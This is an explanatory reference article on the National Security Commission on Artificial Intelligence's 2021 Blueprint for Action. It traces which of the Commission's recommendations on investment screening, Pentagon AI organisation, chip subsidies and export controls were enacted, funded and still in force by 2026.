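# The NSCAI Blueprint for Action: the implementation plan behind the 2021 final report, and what became of it

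## What the Blueprint for Action is and how to read it

The Blueprint for Action is the implementation plan inside the Final Report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary US federal body that advised Congress and the President on AI and national security. The Final Report, published in March 2021, argues for policies in its chapters and uses the Blueprints to assign the resulting tasks to Congress, the President or a named agency, sometimes with a date and a cost. The Commission also drafted statutes and executive orders so that a willing legislator or official could start from finished text.

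Congress created the Commission in August 2018 through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, part of a yearly series of US defense policy laws. The Secretaries of Defense and Commerce and the chairs and ranking members of six congressional committees could appoint its 15 members, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that later sued the Commission. The Commission was due to end in October 2020, but Congress gave it one more year, and it dissolved on 1 October 2021.

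Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice chair. Several members worked in the technology industry, according to biographies in NSCAI's *Organizational Documents* (2020), which EPIC obtained: Safra Catz was co-chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft Research and Andrew Moore led AI at Google Cloud. Chris Darby headed In-Q-Tel, a firm that brings new technology to the CIA, and Gilman Louie had founded it. The scientists and academics were Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Ken Ford of a Florida research institute, William Mark of SRI International and Jose-Marie Griffiths, a university president. The other three members were former officials: Mignon Clyburn (communications regulation), Katharina McFarland (defense acquisition) and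 Jason Matheny (intelligence research).

NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) is 756 pages long. It has sixteen chapters in two parts, one on defense and one on technology competition, followed by the Blueprints and the appendices. Its contents page lists a Blueprint for every chapter except Chapter 4. In NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), which the Commission circulated that January, Chapter 4 covers autonomous weapon systems and the risks of AI-enabled warfare. To find out which agency was to do what about autonomous weapons, readers have only the text of the chapter itself.

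### The parts of an entry

The Chapter 14 *Blueprint for Action*, on protecting American technology from foreign competitors, shows the usual layout. Each entry opens with a one-line recommendation, followed by a paragraph or more on the problem. The actions come next, under headings that name who must act, such as "Action for Congress" or "Actions for the Department of Commerce". Beneath each action, the Commission specifies details such as definitions, partners or steps to take first.

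One recommendation can contain actions for several bodies, and some actions depend on others. For example, to counter foreign programs that recruit US researchers, the Commission wanted Congress to amend the Foreign Agents Registration Act so that recruiters would have to register, and the Justice Department to write new filing rules "should Congress amend" the act. If Congress doesn't amend the act, the Justice Department has no such rules to write, and it would be a mistake to count the department's inaction as a second failure.

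The Blueprint for Action sets few deadlines. The only action in Chapter 14 with a calendar date is the Commerce Department's proposal of its first lists of "emerging" and "foundational" technologies, due by 31 December 2021.

The endnotes are worth reading, because some of the better evidence is in them. The main text asks Commerce to consult outside experts more often. A note gives the reason: the department's own advisory committee on emerging technology did not meet once between June 2018 and May 2020. Other notes direct the reader to draft text. For Chapter 14 that means an annex with a draft executive order on export controls. Draft statutes are in a separate appendix, Draft Legislative Language, which serves the whole Final Report. (The Commission had worked this way since its first quarterly recommendations: NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) already came with bill text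 and a funding table.)

Appendix E, the *Funding Recommendation Table*, lists the costs. Each row has a recommendation, the agency responsible and an amount, which is annual from fiscal year 2022 unless otherwise noted. The amounts range from $1 million for grants to help small firms take part in setting technical standards to $32 billion for civilian AI research in fiscal year 2026. All of them are "initial estimates", according to a closing note. That description is fair, because one row lists a "10-year, $1 billion" intelligence program at $1 billion a year for fiscal years 2022 to 2032, which is eleven years and could total $11 billion.

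Chapters 12, 14 and 16 have Blueprints but no rows in the table, though their proposals can still require funding. In Chapter 14, for example, the Commission asks Commerce to build a network of research centers to advise on export controls and to seek money for it in the President's budget for fiscal year 2022, but Appendix E has no figure for it.

### Authorization, appropriation and four checks

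A federal program normally needs two laws: an authorization, which creates the program or permits spending up to a stated sum, and an appropriation, which supplies the money. The NDAA is an authorization, so it can found an office, order a study or set a spending ceiling without providing any money. For example, Appendix E lists an "initial appropriation" of $40 million for the digital service academy, a new federal school for technologists that the Commission wanted. If Congress had founded the academy in an NDAA, it would still have had to provide the $40 million in a spending bill. An executive order has the same limit, because the President can direct agencies but cannot appropriate money.

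This matters because claims of success tend to stop at an early stage. In September 2021 the Commission announced on Twitter that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", some of them already law. Most bills die. To judge what became of a recommendation, this reference uses a test of its own, which is neither the Commission's nor that of any official scorekeeper:

1. Did Congress enact the text, or did the President or an agency issue the order or rule?
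2. If the proposal needed money, did an appropriation supply it?
3. Does the body, program or rule exist in practice?
4. Is it still in force in 2026?

The third question is needed as well as the first because a law can be in force without being carried out. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress ordered the Commerce Department to identify emerging and foundational technologies that were essential to national security and not yet subject to export controls. By March 2021, as the Commission complains in Chapter 14, the department had not identified any.

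A recommendation can pass all four checks even if the Commission had no influence on the outcome. Agencies and legislators often already had the same idea, and the test measures only whether something happened, which is easier to establish than who deserves credit for it.

### A worked entry: foreign investment screening

The entry on foreign investment also starts from that missing Commerce list. The Treasury Department chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that, as Heifetz and Grotto explain in *CFIUS and America First Investment* (2025), screens foreign investments for national security risks. In 2018, Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which allowed CFIUS to also review some non-controlling investments, meaning stakes too small to give the foreign investor control of the company. The U.S.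 Code (2018) applies this to three kinds of American business: those that own, run or supply critical infrastructure, those that develop or make "critical technologies", and those that hold sensitive personal data.

CFIUS could review some deals that investors did not have to report. An investor in a technology company had to notify CFIUS if the company's product was on an export-control list, but otherwise filing was mostly voluntary. Congress had expected Commerce's new list of emerging and foundational technologies to extend the requirement to newer fields, but there was no list. With rare exceptions, a Chinese fund could therefore buy a minority stake in an American AI company without notifying CFIUS. Two senators from opposite parties, Tom Cotton and Charles Schumer, had written to the Commerce Secretary about the delay as early as November 2019.

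The Commission proposed two remedies. One was to make Commerce finish its list by December 2021. The other, which is the subject of the entry itself, was to stop depending on the list. Congress would amend CFIUS's authorizing law to require investors from "countries of special concern" to disclose every non-controlling investment in "sensitive technologies".

A country of special concern would be any state under the military export restrictions in section 744.21 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations (the Commission names China, Russia and Venezuela) or any state that the Secretary of State designates as a sponsor of terrorism (it names Iran, North Korea and Syria). The definition would change with those lists, without a new act of Congress. "Sensitive technologies" is defined more loosely. The Treasury would write the list, and the Commission gives only examples: AI applications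 relevant to national security, semiconductors, quantum computing and advanced telecommunications equipment. The entry's endnotes do not cite any draft bill text.

The Commission's main reason for separating disclosure from export controls is proportion. Under the 2018 arrangement, the government could widen the duty to disclose only by placing export controls on whole industries, which would hurt American sellers everywhere in order to learn about a few investors. The Commission adds in an endnote that a young company may have no product yet to control, while an investor can already acquire a share of the company. Hanke (2021), in *David Hanke Testimony*, makes the related point that some American firms still had know-how that mattered to national security after their products had become ordinary enough for regulators to relax the controls on them.

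More compulsory filings mean more work for CFIUS. *The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (U.S. Congress, 2018) includes in its findings a warning from the Government Accountability Office that a growing workload could limit what the committee achieves. The Commission anticipated this problem and proposed software to sort filings by risk and a waiver for "trusted investors" with a long record of approvals, but it did not estimate what the staff or the software would cost. Heifetz and Grotto, writing in 2025, want CFIUS reform to reduce red tape instead.

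Evasion is the harder problem, I would have thought, for a rule that depends on where the investor comes from.

*Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, describes "false flagging", in which companies that Beijing ultimately controls hide this and gain access to American markets, talent and even government funding. The entry does not cover how to treat an investor who hides such ties.

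Congress does not appear to have changed the law since. An unofficial copy of the statute on congress.wiki, saved in May 2026, lists the same three kinds of business in the same words as the 2018 code, and it still covers technology companies through the term "critical technologies". The duty to file is elsewhere in the same section, so the match does not rule out an amendment there. But in March 2026 ITIF was still quoting the phrase "country of special concern" from the 2018 act, which treats it as a factor for CFIUS to weigh in a review and does not require anyone to file because of it.

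The proposal was very probably never enacted. Appendix E lists no amount for it, so there is no funding figure to check. Without new legislation, the Treasury's list of sensitive technologies cannot exist in the form the Commission wanted, because by the Commission's account the Treasury lacked the authority to extend mandatory filing beyond export-controlled technologies. No new filing duty would therefore be in force in 2026. The trusted-investor waiver may have done better. The Known Investor Program on which ITIF commented resembles it, at least in name and purpose, though a resemblance five years later is weak evidence that the idea came from the Blueprint.

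### Who wrote the plan, and who could watch

Executives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle helped to write a plan for spending public money on their own field. Their appointments were public from the outset, when Inside Defense reported them. In *Playing Both Sides*, written for EPIC, Winters (2022) objects that companies that regularly compete for defense contracts had leaders on the Commission and "stand to profit" from its recommendations. Winters also points to Schmidt's own holdings, including an early and substantial investment in Rebellion Defense, which builds AI to sell to the military. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argues in *Working the Refs* that Schmidt also helped to shape the later law subsidizing American chipmaking, and that his network of investments could gain from it.

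Some of the plan's proposals fit the objection. Appendix E includes $100 million for the Pentagon to buy and integrate commercial AI for business tasks. Chapter 14 recommends that the White House science office arrange commercial cloud credits for universities, and all four companies sell cloud computing. Other proposals fit it badly. Sellers of the most powerful AI chips would have had to certify their sales to China and report them every quarter, and the investment-screening proposal would have burdened some investment in AI start-ups. Winters shows that commissioners had a stake in the outcome but does not trace any recommendation to a particular company's interest. The commissioners' stake is a reason to examine the spending proposals more closely, but it does not show that they were wrong.

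This was harder for outsiders to judge because they could not watch the Commission work during its first year. All five full meetings it held between March 2019 and January 2020 were closed. EPIC asked for records and access to meetings, got neither, and sued in September 2019. The government argued that the Commission was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request existing records. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument in December 2019, and the Commission began releasing documents the next month.

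The government then argued that an agency under that act could not also be an "advisory committee" under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), McFadden held that it could be both. He also rejected a fallback argument that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, which would have exempted them, because they were temporary and intermittent and all had day jobs. The ruling required the Commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records. Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, expected it to give the public a clearer view of the Commission's final year. The ruling came after the Commission issued its first quarterly recommendations in March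 2020 but before the Final Report. The parties settled in July 2021, and EPIC (2021) reports that the settlement resolved its claim for attorney's fees.

The Commission answers in the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, where it describes itself as "committed to transparency" and cites five public sessions with about 15 hours of deliberation, more than 2,500 pages released under the Freedom of Information Act and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. It also stresses that the commissioners worked across party lines, reached consensus and consulted widely. But the Center for AI and Digital Policy (2021), which commented on the draft, recalled that the Commission had opposed both open meetings and access to its records until the lawsuit forced the change. The preface does not mention the lawsuit or discuss the commissioners' financial interests. When EPIC sought Schmidt's 38-page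 disclosure form, the government withheld all of it.

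## How the Commission's drafts entered the defense acts for 2021 and 2022

The NDAA for fiscal year 2021 became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Emerging Technologies Gain Support*, 2021). The Commission published its Final Report two months later, so the act could not have drawn on the Blueprint for Action. Anything Congress took from the Commission for that act came from the quarterly recommendations of 2020. The NDAA for fiscal year 2022, which President Biden signed on 27 December 2021, was the first that could draw on the Blueprint.

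In the letter that opens its first package, dated March 2020, NSCAI argued that it should not wait another year to share its ideas while Congress was writing the fiscal 2021 authorizations and budgets. The package covers research funding, AI in the Pentagon, the workforce, microchips and 5G, work with allies, and ethics, with a classified annex on foreign threats. The Commission wanted new money for civilian research, but for defense programs it mostly wanted to shift money within the existing total. Its staff wrote the bill text but left the final drafting to Congress and its lawyers.

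### From the Commission's draft to the House bill

On 1 July 2020 the House Armed Services Committee (2020) took up a batch of amendments to the defense bill, including two labeled as the Commission's. The committee's list describes an amendment by James Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, as "NSCAI Recommendations for NDAA", and a second package, by Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, in similar terms. The names of the drafting files also begin with "NSCAI". Langevin's text included the steering committee on emerging technology, AI training for the people who hire technologists, and rewards for staff who study AI in their own time. Stefanik's included part-time jobs for professors in defense laboratories and a review of how the Pentagon buys AI.

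Much of the wording is the Commission's too. In both the Commission's draft and Langevin's amendment, a service member who finishes an approved online AI course can earn a 24-hour pass, and a civilian can earn up to eight hours of leave. The House drafters' changes were mostly of two kinds. They removed the clauses that let the Pentagon spend up to $20 million on the online courses and $2.5 million on the hiring course. They also removed most of what the Commission had wanted from other agencies, such as the Department of Homeland Security, probably because the armed services committees write law for the Pentagon and other committees oversee the rest of the government.

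The House text was stricter than the Commission's draft in one place. The Commission had set an "objective" that 20 percent of the relevant staff would complete the hiring course in the first year, and Langevin's amendment required the Secretary of Defense to ensure that they did.

### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

The Pentagon founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to spread the use of AI through the armed forces. Its director reported to the department's chief information officer, which the Commission thought was too low to overcome resistance from the services. The Commission cited the Strategic Capabilities Office, another small innovation office, which had gained visibility and resources when it reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The Commission's draft put the center under the Secretary, who could delegate oversight only to the Deputy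 Secretary.

Congress adopted the idea with a time limit. Section 232, reproduced in ETO AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), requires the director to report to the Deputy Secretary "without intervening authority" for two years. The arrangement would continue after 1 January 2023 only if the Deputy Secretary decided it should and notified the defense committees at least 30 days beforehand.

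The Commission was not alone in proposing to put the Joint AI Center directly under the Deputy Secretary of Defense. A committee draft held by the National Security Archive already included the change, and FedScoop's *Lawmakers want Joint AI Center directly under deputy secretary of Defense* attributes the proposal to the House subcommittee on emerging threats. The subcommittee could have borrowed it from the Commission's March package. The subcommittee also proposed a board for the center, which the Commission had not asked for that March. Congress enacted a version of the board in Section 233, as a panel of outside advisers. The Commission's other proposal for the center was that a three-star officer keep running it while its programs matured, with civilian leadership possible later. None of the act's six sections on AI and emerging technology in the Pentagon (231 to 236) sets the director's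 rank.

The center's buying authority has an even weaker link to the Commission. The March package has no such proposal for the center, and FedScoop reported that congressional leaders were already interested in the idea. The center previously had no buying authority, according to C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020). In Section 808, Congress ordered the Secretary to give the director the purchasing powers of an agency head. Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* reproduces the opening of that section. Inside Defense reported that new contracts were capped at $75 million a year through fiscal 2025. The cap limited spending but did not appropriate any money.

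The new reporting line easily passes the first of the four checks, and it needed no money of its own. The Pentagon absorbed the center into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022, but the requirement survived because Congress had defined the center to include "any successor". The time limits Congress wrote into the 2021 act matter more, because by 2026 both the reporting line and the buying authority have expired unless renewed.

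### The steering committee, line by line

The proposal for a steering committee is the best one to follow word by word, because Congress rewrote it twice. The Commission wanted to revive a panel that had pushed new technology through the Pentagon from 2014 to 2018, with the same three chairs: the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs (the military's second-ranking officer) and, for the intelligence agencies, the Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence. The Defense Department's leaders had dissolved the panel and moved its work into their broader defense strategy.

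The final column below follows the amended text in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 216*.

| | Commission draft, March 2020 | House amendment, July 2020 | 2021 act, Section 236 | 2022 act, Section 216 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | The law itself creates it | The law itself creates it | The Secretary of Defense "may" create it | The Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence "may jointly" create it |
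| Chairs | Deputy Secretary, Vice Chairman, Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence | Deputy Secretary, Vice Chairman, Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security | None named | The Commission's three |
| Other members | Defense and intelligence officials whom the chairs choose | Defense officials whom the chairs choose | Four under secretaries, the chief information officer and others whom the Secretary chooses | Defense and intelligence officials whom the Secretary and the Director choose |
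| Advises | The Secretary and the Director | The Secretary | The Secretary | The Secretary and the Director |
| End date | None | None | 1 October 2024 | 1 October 2025 |

The House drafters first replaced the intelligence community's representative with a Pentagon official. In the final 2021 act, Congress also dropped the chairs and made the committee optional. A year later, it restored almost everything the Commission had asked for but left the committee optional.

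That exception undoes most of the proposal because, by the Commission's own account, the Pentagon and the intelligence director could already set up such a committee without legislation. The Commission wanted a statute so that the committee would outlast changes of leadership, which the earlier panel had not. By writing "may", Congress left the two departments free to form the committee or not, as before.

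Congress improved on the draft in one respect. The Commission explained that it wanted a committee that could direct changes to existing programs, but its bill text gave the committee only a general power to recommend. Section 236 at least lists what the recommendations can cover, including changes to established programs and to the guidance that shapes the defense budget.

The steering committee therefore passes the first check in a weakened form, but its enactment does not show that it ever met. The authority for it ended on 1 October 2025 under the 2022 amendment. Lawmakers have since returned to the idea in stronger terms. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* describes a provision in the compromise defense bill for fiscal 2026 that would require the Secretary to form a new panel with a narrower subject, advanced AI.

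### Responsible buying and faster hiring

Section 235 of the 2021 defense act gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to assess whether the department had the money and expertise to buy AI responsibly, and another 30 days to brief the defense committees on the results. *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, makes this study sound like a rule on purchasing. It lists among the act's highlights an order to the Pentagon to take steps to ensure that the AI it acquires is ethically and responsibly developed.

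Like the enacted section, the Commission's draft called for an assessment rather than a purchasing rule. The Commission wanted the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director each to assess themselves and tell Congress what they lacked. Congress kept the assessment for the Pentagon alone and added a question about how the department could best put ethical standards into its buying processes and supply chains. Stefanik's amendment had required a written report, but the enacted section requires only a briefing, which is harder for anyone outside the committees to find. The assessment was a single exercise due by 30 June 2021, so the requirement is no longer in force in 2026. A reader who wants to know whether the Pentagon buys AI responsibly has to look at its later policies.

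The clearest trace of the Commission's drafting is in Section 1751, a less prominent part of the act that deals with hiring AI specialists. Its title, some twenty words long, matches the Commission's draft almost exactly, and it has the same stated aim of making an organization's leaders take more responsibility for whom it hires. The Commission wanted the Secretary to issue new guidance within 180 days and specified the contents, including panels of experts to judge applicants and bonuses for referrals. According to Stanford HAI, Congress required the Secretary to review the existing guidance and issue new guidance if needed, so a Secretary who found the existing guidance adequate could leave it unchanged.

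### The National AI Initiative Act

The largest AI measure in the 2021 act, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, came mostly from outside the Commission. Members of the House introduced it on 12 March 2020. The Commission's first package cites a web page from 29 March, so the Commission finished that package after the bill was introduced. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, offered the measure as an amendment to the defense bill on the same day as the Langevin and Stefanik packages, and the committee's list does not mention the Commission in describing her amendment.

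Through the Initiative, Congress set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research (Section 5102), a committee of agencies (5103) and a committee of outside advisers (5104). It allowed the National Science Foundation to fund a network of research institutes (5201) and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a framework for managing AI risks (5301).

Some of this resembles the Commission's March proposals, but the purposes differ. The Commission wanted NIST to lead a documentation strategy that the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies would have to follow, recording where data came from and how each model had performed in tests. NIST's framework is for AI systems in general. The Commission also wanted a group of ethics experts to brief officials every year, whereas the advisers in Section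 5104 report to the President and the new office on subjects that include competitiveness and the workforce. The task force on a National AI Research Resource (Section 5106) more plausibly came from the Commission, which drafted one, though Stanford HAI says it played a leading role in shaping that provision.

Under the U.S. Code, the Initiative runs for ten years from 1 January 2021. It is one of the few AI provisions of the 2021 act with a legal basis well beyond 2026.

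### What the 2022 act added

After publishing the Final Report, the Commission stayed open for another seven months to promote it. Those months covered most of the time Congress spent writing the next defense act. The Senate committee reported its bill on 22 September 2021 and the House passed its own the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act*.

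On 26 May 2021, Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, submitted an amendment on technical careers to a Senate bill on research and competitiveness (Congressional Record, 2021). The amendment would require the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, to create new job categories within 270 days, including one for AI. It would also require the armed services to create career fields in software, data science and AI where people could be promoted without becoming managers.

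The amendment does not mention the Commission, but it probably originated there. Bennet submitted two other amendments that day, one for a reserve corps of civilian technologists and one for a Technology Competitiveness Council, and both were Commission proposals. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which set it aside for possible later consideration.

A version of the civilian half became law in December. According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022), Section 1118 requires the personnel office to "establish or update" job categories for software development, software engineering, data science and data management. The deadline is still 270 days, but AI no longer has its own category, and the office could comply by revising an existing one. The summary lists nothing like the military half and no provision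 specifically on recruiting digital talent, though Section 1118 comes closest to the latter.

Other sections fit the Commission's program without any proof that it wrote them:

- **Data repositories (Section 232).** The title promises a pilot program. By Stanford HAI's account the Secretary had only to study the idea and recommend within 270 days whether to go ahead with shared, unclassified data for training AI.
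- **Executive education (Section 228).** The Pentagon had two years to start courses on emerging technology for its senior leaders. Within five years the courses were to become compulsory for all generals, admirals and senior civilian executives.
- **Digital infrastructure (Section 1531).** A working group had to plan the computing systems on which the Pentagon would develop and test AI, and report to Congress within 180 days.

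### "AI-ready" by 2025

These sections bear on the Commission's main goal for the Pentagon, which was to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The Commission meant that service members would have basic digital skills, and the software and infrastructure to use AI routinely in training, exercises and operations. This is a sensible description of a modern military, but it is hard to tell when a department that large has achieved it.

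Section 226 of the 2022 act came closest to setting a test for AI readiness. It gave the Secretary 180 days to set objectives for using AI across the department, and required the military departments and other offices to create measures of progress. The measures had to cover gaps in skills, investment, war games, logistics, and business functions such as human resources and healthcare. But Congress let the Pentagon decide what level of progress was enough and did not adopt the Commission's definition of "AI-ready", so officials and critics could have used different measures to judge whether the department was AI-ready in 2025.

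The Commission sought $8 billion a year for defense AI research. It noted in its first package that the Pentagon had requested $800 million for fiscal 2021 to develop AI and another $1.7 billion for autonomy that relies on it. The total, $2.5 billion, is less than a third of the target. But the Commission warned that the figures left out a good deal of research in the services' own laboratories, and much of the spending on autonomy goes to vehicles and weapons more than to AI research. How close any later budget appears to $8 billion therefore depends on whether autonomy and the laboratories are counted.

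### Section 247: making the Pentagon answer

Section 247 of the 2022 act, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, also required the Secretary of Defense to report to the defense committees every year for two years on each of the Commission's recommendations about the Defense Department. The Secretary had to state whether the department would carry out each one and, if so, provide a plan, a timeline and any extra money or legal powers required. If the Secretary thought a recommendation unwise or impractical, or held that the department was already doing the work under another name, he had to justify that conclusion.

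Yearly briefings were to cover progress, the programs involved and the money each received. Together, the reports and briefings would provide enough information to make most of the four checks on the defense part of the plan. They would also cover more than the Blueprint, because the section applies to the quarterly recommendations as well as the Final Report.

The reporting requirement is weak because it let the Secretary, whose department was under review, decide that a recommendation was already under way. An agency can nearly always find an existing project that resembles what it has been asked to do. Outsiders are poorly placed to dispute that judgment, because Section 247 does not require the Secretary to publish the reports. Congress could have added such a requirement. In the July 2020 batch of amendments, for example, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin had proposed that the Pentagon post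 its list of suspect Chinese and Russian universities on a searchable public website. The duty to report ended in December 2023, two years before the deadline for being AI-ready had fully passed.

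## Chips, export controls and research money

The Commission's civilian proposals cost far more than its plans for reorganizing the Pentagon. The semiconductor rows of Appendix E add up to $34 billion, and the yearly budget for civilian AI research rises to $32 billion. Export controls have no row in the table, but companies in other countries were more likely to notice them than any other part of the plan.

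### Chip subsidies and the tax credit

Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced the first CHIPS bill in June 2020, nine months before the Final Report, and Michael McCaul and Doris Matsui introduced a House version. The first provision after the title in the House text of the *CHIPS for America Act* is a tax credit for investment in chipmaking. The credit started at 40 percent, the rate the Commission later recommended.

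Congress left the credit out of the 2021 defense act but included much of the rest. It authorized grants for chip factories and told the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center and a program for advanced packaging, which joins several chips so that they perform as one. Appendix E, published two months later, also recommends that the government "establish" the center and the packaging program. Both were already in law by then but had no funding.

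The money came in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022.

| Proposal | Commission's request | CHIPS Act of 2022 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory grants | $15 billion | $39 billion in incentives | 49 projects; $13.1 billion paid out by April |
| Investment tax credit | 40 percent | 25 percent | 35 percent; closes to new construction after 31 December |
| National Semiconductor Technology Center | $2 billion over five years | A share of $11 billion for research | Commerce canceled the operator's award and plans to run the center itself |
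| Advanced packaging | $5 billion over five years | A share of the same $11 billion | Commerce ended one of three awards and has not decided on the others |

Congress provided much more grant money than the Commission had requested. The *Funding Recommendation Table* assumes an average of $3 billion a project, so the Commission's request would have paid for about five. The Commerce Department spread about $31.7 billion in direct funding over 49 projects at 24 companies, according to *Semiconductors*, an August 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office. Most of the projects make chips, but some of the newest awards are for magnets and metals.

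The amount paid out is a poor guide to how much has been built. Intel received $7.865 billion of the $13.1 billion paid out, or 60 percent. In August 2025, Commerce amended Intel's agreement, took 9.9 percent of the company's shares and removed the construction milestones it had not yet reached. Under the new terms, Intel's six projects counted as complete once the company had spent the award amount on eligible costs, which it already had. The other recipients still have to reach milestones to be paid. By April 2026, eleven of them had completed 24 milestones, all on time, and 125 were still in progress.

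The tax credit has come closer to the Commission's figure. Congress raised it from 25 to 35 percent for property that enters service after 2025 (Leddy, *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*), but did not move its end date of 31 December 2026. ITIF (2024) had asked Congress to extend the credit to the end of the decade and to include chip design firms. In August 2026 the two senior members of the Senate Finance Committee, Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden, also called for an extension. They traced the credit to their own 2021 bill and did not mention the Commission.

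Targeted News Service carried Cornyn's announcement of an extension bill with Mark Kelly on 20 November. 박 (2026) reports in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*, on the Korean site iNews24, that the extension would last five years and that the present cutoff applies to the start of construction. Unless Congress acts, a factory must therefore break ground by the end of December 2026 to qualify.

The tax credit and the grants pass the first three of the four checks and are still in force as of early December 2026. The Commission can claim less credit for them than for any other part of the plan, because it endorsed a campaign that already had sponsors in both parties and both houses. Its endorsement may have helped win votes for the money in 2022, but that is hard to measure.

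### The center and the packaging program

The research part of the chip program did worse. Congress appropriated $11 billion for it, and Commerce later canceled awards worth $7.8 billion. The department has spent $506.8 million, about 5 percent of the appropriation, according to GAO.

Most of the canceled money was for the center. Commerce had awarded $7.4 billion, more than three times what the Commission had requested, to a new nonprofit called Natcast. Natcast signed up 200 member companies and universities and chose operators or sites for three facilities, including one for research on the most advanced lithography. In August 2025, Commerce told Natcast that the government had set it up in violation of federal law and that the agreement was void. Natcast laid off its whole staff the next month. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, but $64.1 million went to leases and other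 closing costs.

In April 2026, Commerce issued a new charter under which it will run the center itself. Congress had told Commerce to work with the Defense Department to set up a consortium that included companies, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. A month after issuing the charter, Commerce officials told the auditors that they had not yet approached any of the three agencies. The charter also omits the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategy on Microelectronics Research* (2024), which by law is supposed to guide the center's research.

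Even before the cuts, the packaging program was small compared with the $5 billion the Commission wanted. In January 2025, Commerce awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University. One of them received about $11.3 million, was not paid for the milestones it completed after April 2025, and stopped work in February 2026. Commerce terminated another award in April, and in July it was still deciding whether to amend or cancel the other two.

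Commerce is still spending on chip research. Its laboratories are continuing 64 projects on measurement and standards, and since September 2025 the department has awarded $900 million to three companies in exchange for equity. It also plans about $2 billion for quantum computing. GAO could not tell from what Commerce has published how these awards relate to the programs Congress required. GAO recommended that Commerce make plans and timelines for the center and the packaging program, and Commerce agreed.

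The results of the four checks are unusual for both programs. Congress passed the law, appropriated more than enough money and has not repealed anything, but in 2026 neither program is working as Congress intended. Judged only on legislation and appropriations, both would count as clear successes.

### Lithography machines and AI chips

The Commission thought export controls on algorithms would probably fail because algorithms were already widely available and in commercial use. Hardware was easier to control, but the Commission warned that sweeping restrictions on general-use chips would reduce American firms' sales and could make the United States less competitive overall.

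The Commission preferred to restrict the machines that make chips. China bought 29 percent of the world's imports of such equipment from 2014 to 2018, and none of the largest makers were Chinese. The most important machines are for photolithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. The *Blueprint for Action* names two kinds. It describes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines as the only ones able to mass-produce chips at the 5-nanometer generation or beyond. Argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines use an older light source, and the better ones can reach generations below 16 nanometers. The Commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse licenses by default for exports of either kind to China. It expected this to keep China from building its own cutting-edge factories and to make China's existing equipment harder to repair.

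A draft executive order in the Chapter 14 annex sets out a test for export controls. Controls should target choke points where they would hurt a rival's military more than American industry. Officials should estimate how long the rival would need to develop a substitute, and should coordinate with any ally that could sell the same product. The order would have given the State Department 180 days to arrange a meeting with the Dutch and the Japanese. No President appears to have issued it.

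The Commission's plan for AI chips themselves was milder. Companies could keep selling the most powerful ones to China if they certified that the buyer would not use them for designated human rights abuses, such as mass surveillance, and sent the Commerce Department a quarterly list of sales, quantities and customers. The Commission wanted to deter American companies from knowingly helping with abuses, and it conceded that such controls would not stop a determined adversary from obtaining the technology.

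On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department went much further, requiring licenses to sell China AI chips above a performance threshold and generally refusing to grant them. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a license. The threshold exempted most ordinary chips, so the controls were less sweeping than those the Commission had warned against. But the United States acted before the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to match it, which the draft order's test was meant to prevent.

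The allies followed in 2023. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced ArF immersion machines in September. Both used national rules, as the Commission had urged, instead of relying on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country export-control group that works by consensus and includes Russia. But the Dutch rule left out older immersion machines, and ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, kept selling them to China.

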